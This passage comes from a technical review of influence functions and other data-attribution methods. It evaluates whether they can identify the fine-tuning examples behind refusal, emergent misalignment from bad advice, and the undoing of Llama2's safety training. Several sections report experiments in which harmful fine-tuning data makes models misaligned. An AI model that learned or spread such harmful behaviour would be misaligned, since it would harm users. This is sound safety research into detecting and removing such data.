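Deleting the influential examples should have weakened refusal more than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight should have strengthened it. Neither happened on either test. Rewriting the influential examples had much larger effects, although rewriting random ones had nearly as large an effect in one of the four comparisons.

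The influence formula estimates the effect of reweighting an example, not of rewriting its answer. The rewriting results suggest that EK-FAC found questions related to the behaviour but did not correctly predict what the original answers contributed. Finding those questions can help a developer decide which examples to edit, but it does not provide a causal explanation.

Luo and colleagues cite an earlier report of the same weakness, Rosser and Lee's July 2026 blog post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, including bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour they removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% of the examples and retrained. For most behaviours, with refusal the main exception, EK-FAC did no better than random removal,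 but neither did probes of the model's hidden states or a language model that read and scored every example.

When every method fails, the cause may be how the model learned the behaviour. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the seven behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning mainly moves the model into an assistant role it had already learned, along with that role's habits. If so, no small set of fine-tuning examples is responsible, and even a perfect attribution method would fail this test. Grosse and colleagues had also found that influence was spread widely across the pretraining data. For eight outputs of their largest model, no single training sequence had enough estimated influence to multiply the output's probability by 2.7.

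That excuse does not apply to a control experiment in which Rosser and Lee knew the cause. Fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice can produce emergent misalignment, in which the model also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of such advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Then, for each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

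| Method | Share of risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Hidden-state changes | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

EK-FAC removed slightly more of the risky advice than the method based on hidden-state changes, but it left about twice as many misaligned answers. The risky examples it missed apparently mattered more.

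### Which bad advice matters most

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, had more success with emergent misalignment. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Every example was harmful, so the task was to find those that contributed most to the misalignment. They sampled ten answers from the fine-tuned model to each of 44 questions and had another model score the answers for misalignment.

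Paulo and colleagues weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was from the average for that question. Like the sentence pairs in Sindlinger's study, this cancels what good and bad answers have in common, such as being advice in English. Luo and colleagues used no such contrast, which may partly explain their weaker results. Paulo and colleagues then tried various ways of removing 20% of the training examples and retrained the model 12 times for each one.

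| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Least harmful 20% according to Wildguard | about 47% |

Removing the examples that Wildguard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference. Wildguard has little basis for ranking examples when all of them are harmful, so Paulo and colleagues also tested an even mixture of good and bad advice. Wildguard separated the good advice from the bad almost perfectly, and better than EK-FAC did, but filtering by EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by Wildguard.

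Training on small parts of the data produced larger differences. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on the most influential tenth raised the rate of misaligned answers by about 20 points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. The rate also tended to rise with predicted influence across the groups in between, so the scores carry information about ordinary examples as well as extreme ones. Part of the effect reflects how well the model learned to give bad advice. Training on the least influential fifth also reduced bad advice on the training topic, from about 95% to just under 80%.

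The gain is small for a developer who wants a safer model, because removing the 1,180 most influential examples left almost nine-tenths of the misaligned answers. EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient similarity with normalised gradients, so the Hessian added little here.

Paulo and colleagues found the same pattern with gradient similarity in ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families. In each, removing the most influential examples left a less misaligned model than removing the least influential ones. But which examples were most influential varied between models. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, while correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on automotive advice and sometimes negative on career and education advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally worked less well than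 filtering it with OLMo's own. BM25 and Wildguard rank the examples identically for every model, so their rankings cannot reflect these differences.

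## Three explanations for the failures, and how well each holds

Whether influence functions are worth improving depends on why they fail. Better algorithms could reduce errors in the Hessian, but more computation would not help if the definition of influence measures the wrong thing. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to both problems, and to models that have not clearly converged.

### Errors in the Hessian

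Li and colleagues argue that damping swamps the Hessian in large models. Their Theorem 1 concerns a Hessian H with n rows whose rank, the number of independent directions in which the loss curves, is far below n. It states that

(H + λI)⁻¹ ≈ I/λ, with an error of about ‖H‖/λ²

where ‖H‖ is the largest curvature. Multiplying by I/λ rescales every gradient equally, so the influence function would rank examples exactly as gradient similarity does. Li and colleagues expect models fine-tuned with LoRA to have low-rank Hessians of this kind.

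The paper supports the theorem with a simulation and its retrieval scores. The simulation inverted random matrices with 128, 512 and 2,048 rows, using λ = 0.1. The larger the matrix, the more its damped inverse looked like the identity matrix. In the retrieval tests, leaving out the Hessian often changed little. LiSSA and gradient similarity matched in accuracy on each of the three harmful-data mixtures with Mistral (82.5%, 35.0% and 21.2%).

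The theorem does not hold as stated. The checks in the next four paragraphs are analysis, not published findings. The proof expands the inverse as a series:

(H + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) · (I − H/λ + (H/λ)² − …)

This series converges only if every curvature is smaller than λ, and low rank does not ensure that. For example, if a direction has curvature 10 and λ = 0.1, the damped inverse multiplies a gradient in that direction by 1/10.1, or about 0.099, while I/λ multiplies it by 10. The true error is about 9.9, but the theorem's formula gives 10/0.1² = 1,000.

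The usual damping rule makes the problem worse. It sets λ to a tenth of a layer's average curvature, so the largest curvature is always at least ten times λ. If only 10 of 1,000 directions have any curvature, their average curvature is 1,000 times λ.

The flat directions contribute nothing to the influence score, however many there are, even though the damped inverse equals 1/λ in them. The Gauss–Newton matrix is built from the same output derivatives as the training gradients, so no training gradient has a component in a flat direction. Heavy damping can still reduce influence to gradient similarity, as in the two-parameter example with λ = 100, but whether it does depends on the size of the curvature, not on the rank.

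The simulation has a similar weakness. Suppose a matrix with 2,048 rows has curvature 10 in a single direction, spread evenly over all the parameters. With λ = 0.1, each off-diagonal entry of the damped inverse is about 2,000 times smaller than the diagonal entries, so a picture of the inverse looks like the identity matrix. But along the curved direction, I/λ is too large by a factor of 101.

The retrieval scores do not fit the theorem well either. If the damped inverse were close to I/λ, DataInf should also have matched gradient similarity. With 20 harmful examples out of 80, DataInf's accuracy on Llama2 was 52.5%, compared with 29.2% for gradient similarity, and on Mistral it was 7.5%, compared with 35.0%.

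A simpler explanation for LiSSA's close match is that it ran for only ten steps. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that stopping after J steps has roughly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping λ, where α is the scaling factor. To guarantee convergence, α must be below 1/(‖G‖ + λ), where ‖G‖ is the largest curvature of the Gauss–Newton matrix. Stopping after ten steps therefore adds more than a tenth of the largest curvature to the damping, which hides most of the differences among flatter directions.

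### Whether better curvature helps

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate estimates of the Hessian consistently gave better predictions of retrained models' outputs, which is evidence that the Hessian contributes something useful to the scores. They used networks small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian and trained them on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. To test the predictions, they retrained the networks about 5,000 times per setting on random halves of the data. The exact Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix gave the best predictions, and K-FAC gave the worst.

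Hong and colleagues also measured how much each approximation contributed to the gap between the exact Hessian and K-FAC. The table shows each approximation's percentage share of the added curvature error and of the lost predictive accuracy, for an eight-layer network after 10 and 1,000 passes through the data.

| Approximation added | Error, 10 passes | Accuracy lost, 10 passes | Error, 1,000 passes | Accuracy lost, 1,000 passes |
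|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton instead of Hessian | 3.5 | 71.6 | 0.04 | 5.2 |
| No curvature between layers | 6.7 | 13.1 | 8.3 | 47.0 |
| EK-FAC within layers | 29.6 | −2.3 | 50.7 | 8.7 |
| K-FAC instead of EK-FAC | 60.2 | 17.6 | 41.0 | 39.2 |

A small error in the curvature can greatly reduce accuracy. After ten passes, switching to the Gauss–Newton matrix accounted for only 3.5% of the error but 71.6% of the loss in accuracy. The differences between methods narrowed as training went on, but they could still matter for language models, which developers rarely train to convergence. Hong and colleagues did not test transformers, the type of network language models use.

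Wang and colleagues studied larger networks, including GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Their method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC solution and improves it with iterations like LiSSA's, using EK-FAC's curvature estimates to speed up progress in flat directions. It usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. They compared its predictions with the results of retraining on random halves of the data, averaged over several random seeds. For GPT-2 alone, this took 1,000 fine-tuning runs.

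ASTRA's rank correlation with retraining was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging scores from several trained models often raised it to 0.6. ASTRA beat EK-FAC in almost all settings. The gain was largest on a convolutional image network, where the correlation for averaged scores was 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes extra assumptions about convolutional layers, so the gain on language models may be smaller. On two image datasets, Wang and colleagues also found that predictions became much worse when they removed the low-curvature directions, which LiSSA handles badly when it stops early.

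Another approach avoids inverting the Hessian altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, add random noise to the parameters around the trained model while continuing to take training steps. They record the losses on the training and test examples as the parameters move, and define influence as

influence of z on the test example = −Cov(loss on z, loss on the test example)

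If two losses rise and fall together as the parameters vary, training more on one example should also lower the loss on the other. The parameters vary more in flat directions than in steep ones, so this covariance reflects curvature. Near a well-behaved minimum, the covariance of the parameters is approximately H⁻¹, so the covariance of the two losses is approximately tᵀH⁻¹g, which is the classical formula. A penalty on moving away from the trained parameters acts as damping. The method is "Hessian-free" because it doesn't compute the Hessian, but it still accounts for curvature, which gradient similarity ignores.

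On an image classifier, the Bayesian influence function predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC, and both did better than gradient similarity. On a fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a very small language model, the Bayesian influence function did worse than EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues, who ran the fine-tuning, attribute this to the difficulty of sampling the parameters of language models. The method was faster on larger models, taking about a hundredth of EK-FAC's time to score 400 training sequences against 18 test outputs. But they compared only the compute used on those models, not the accuracy of the predictions, because retraining would have taken too much compute.

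Poor curvature estimates therefore explain some of the failures, and researchers can improve these estimates. They probably do not explain all of Li's results, since EK-FAC was only slightly better than gradient similarity at finding unsafe data in tests by Jiao and colleagues.

### Models that have not converged

Li and colleagues also tracked accuracy during fine-tuning. RepSim performed well throughout, while DataInf and gradient similarity stayed poor and unstable as the model converged. Li and colleagues suggest that gradients stop pointing consistently towards a minimum late in training, and that convergence is hard to judge in a network with many minima.

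If lack of convergence were the main problem, the scores should have improved as training went on. The instability may instead come from the gradients of confidently predicted tokens, which shrink by the factor 1 − p that Yu and colleagues identified.

Bae and colleagues provide a better analysis of convergence. They compared influence estimates with the results of deleting one example and retraining, and separated the mismatch into five parts. The first arises because retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum from the original model's. The second comes from damping, which holds the parameters near their current values. The third occurs when the original training stopped early, because further training then changes the model even if no example is removed. The last two are the errors from treating the network as linear and from approximating the iHVP. For most networks, these two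 were at least ten times smaller than the others.

Bae and colleagues concluded that the damped formula accurately answers a different question. They call the answer the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the substitute for retraining against which Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC. Let θₛ be the trained parameters, whether or not they have converged. In the notation used earlier, the PBRF gives the parameters θ that minimise

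(1/N) · Σ Dᵢ(θ) + ε·L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θₛ‖²

The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to their current values. It uses the Bregman divergence, which for outputs y and current outputs yₛ is

D(y, yₛ) = L(y) − L(yₛ) − ∇L(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ)

This is how far the loss lies above its tangent at the current outputs. It is zero when the outputs stay the same, and it is never negative because cross-entropy is convex in the outputs. For cross-entropy, minimising the first term amounts to training the model to reproduce its own current predictions. The second term changes the weight on example z, with ε = −1/N for a deletion, and the third penalises changes to the parameters.

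When ε is zero, θₛ minimises this expression even if training stopped early. The curvature at θₛ is exactly G + λI, so a small ε moves the parameters by −ε(G + λI)⁻¹g. This is the damped Gauss–Newton formula that researchers already used, and *Steering by Influence* describes it as exact for the PBRF.

Bae and colleagues tested this on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, deleting 20 random examples one at a time. The table shows the correlation between the influence estimates and the actual changes in test loss.

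| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The −0.55 correlation probably reflects a few extreme values, since the rank correlation for the same network was 0.01. The contrast with the PBRF is still large. Bae and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on text and found that stopping training early contributed most to its mismatch. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, presents the PBRF as a response to the original formula's poor performance.

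The computation can be accurate when judged against the PBRF, but this changes what an influence score means. The developer in the fraud example wants to know how the model would behave if it had never seen a certain training example. The PBRF describes how the finished model would behave if it were made worse at that example while changing as little else as possible. The answers can differ because an example seen early in training may have affected everything the model learned afterwards. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is still useful for tasks such as finding mislabelled data. They also argue that retraining is a poor standard for a model whose training stopped early, because it mixes the effect of deleting the example with the effect of extra training.

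*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) proves that the gap between two training runs with slightly different data weights can grow exponentially with the amount of training, and reports such growth in practice. The influence formula assumes that the gap stays proportional to the change in weight.

Schioppa and colleagues measured the effect by continuing to train a partly trained BERT, an older language model, with the weight of one example slightly reduced. They repeated this for 32 training examples, keeping the data order fixed, and tracked the loss on 16 test examples. After a few steps, the influence scores correlated strongly with the actual changes in loss, but the correlation then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For an image network, the correlation started lower and also declined.

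Schioppa and colleagues concluded that influence functions can forecast the effects of a short period of further training but not those of a full retraining. The short-range forecasts were useful for correcting BERT's mistakes. Training the model for at most 50 steps on influential examples, relabelled where necessary, worked much better than using random examples.

Wang and colleagues later found correlations of around 0.5 with full retraining, which suggests that this conclusion was too strong. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues removed half the data at a time and averaged over random seeds, which cancels much of the divergence between individual runs. Influence scores may therefore predict the average effect of removing many examples much better than the effect of removing one example in a particular run.

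None of this explains Li's retrieval failures very well. Making a trained model worse at giving harmful answers should reduce its harmful output more than making it worse at describing how to recycle paper. An accurate PBRF should therefore rank the harmful examples higher even if the model has not converged.

### Parameters, loss and behaviour

Li and colleagues' most fundamental objection is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not match changes in behaviour. They compared the original Llama2 with versions fine-tuned on harmless, harmful and mixed data, using the attack success rate, which is the share of held-out harmful requests that a model answers harmfully.

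| Models compared | Difference in attack success rate (points) | Distance between parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original and harmless | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Original and harmful | 90.71 | 0.13 |
| Original and mixed | 90.24 | 0.11 |
| Harmless and harmful | 90.47 | 0.18 |
| Harmless and mixed | 90.00 | 0.16 |
| Harmful and mixed | 0.47 | 0.16 |

Li and colleagues found that training on harmless data moved the parameters as far as training on harmful data did, but only the harmful data undid the safety training. They also found that the parameters kept moving after the losses had levelled off.

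This shows that the length of a parameter change is a poor guide to behaviour. Influence functions also take its direction into account, because they multiply the change by the test gradient. A small example, again analysis and not a published finding, shows why direction matters. Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradient of the loss on a harmful answer is (0, 10). One training set moves the parameters by (0.13, 0) and another by (0, −0.13), so both changes have length 0.13. The first leaves the loss on the harmful answer roughly unchanged, while the second lowers it by about 1.3, which makes the answer about 3.7 times as likely.

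Li's own distances suggest that direction mattered. If two changes of length 0.13 are at right angles, their endpoints are 0.18 apart, which is the distance between the harmless and harmful models. But the mixed model behaves like the harmful model even though it is equally far from both. Li and colleagues did not report how far each model moved along the test gradient, which is the relevant quantity.

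A narrower version of their objection still holds, because influence functions predict the loss on a particular answer, while a developer cares about what the model does. Suppose a model always gives its most likely answer. Raising the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in a thousand lowers the loss on that answer by 6.9 but may not change the model's output. If the only possible answers are refusing and complying, raising the probability of complying from 49% to 51% lowers the loss by only 0.04 but changes the output from refusing to complying. Paulo and colleagues partly addressed this problem by weighting the gradient of each sampled answer by how misaligned the answer was.

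The loss also counts every token of an answer, including those that only determine its format. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, September 2026) measured how much this matters. It put each of five question sets, covering subjects such as general knowledge, arithmetic and code, into seven answer formats, including true/false, multiple choice and JSON. It then compared the gradients of 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets.

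After a correction for noise, datasets with different questions but the same answer format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4. When the questions were the same but the type of format differed, the similarity was close to zero. The pattern held for eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early pretraining onwards. Kim and colleagues used cosine similarity, which already normalises the gradients, so the normalisation that helped TracIn find harmful data does not remove the effect.

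The bias also appeared in data that LESS selected for fine-tuning. When the target was a multiple-choice exam, examples with single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the available data.

Format may explain some of Li's stranger results. For an answer about insider trading, DataInf ranked a text on recycling paper first, and both were numbered lists. MathQA, where the gradient methods did well, has a fixed template for each category. The explanation fits Grammars less well, because the gradient methods did poorly there even though its categories also have distinctive answers, such as words with asterisks for vowels.

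A high score for an example with the right format may be correct. Training on numbered lists probably makes another numbered list more likely, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that data in the target's format often improves test results. They did not retrain any models to separate the effect of format from the effect of relevant content.

Kim and colleagues also tested gradient similarity without the Hessian. Many examples share a format, so the loss may curve sharply in the directions that control format, and the inverse Hessian would give those directions less weight. *Steering by Influence* makes the related argument that correcting for curvature favours influence specific to a concept over changes that affect the model broadly. Repeating Kim's experiment with accurate curvature estimates would show how much of the format bias comes from leaving out the Hessian and how much from the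 loss itself.
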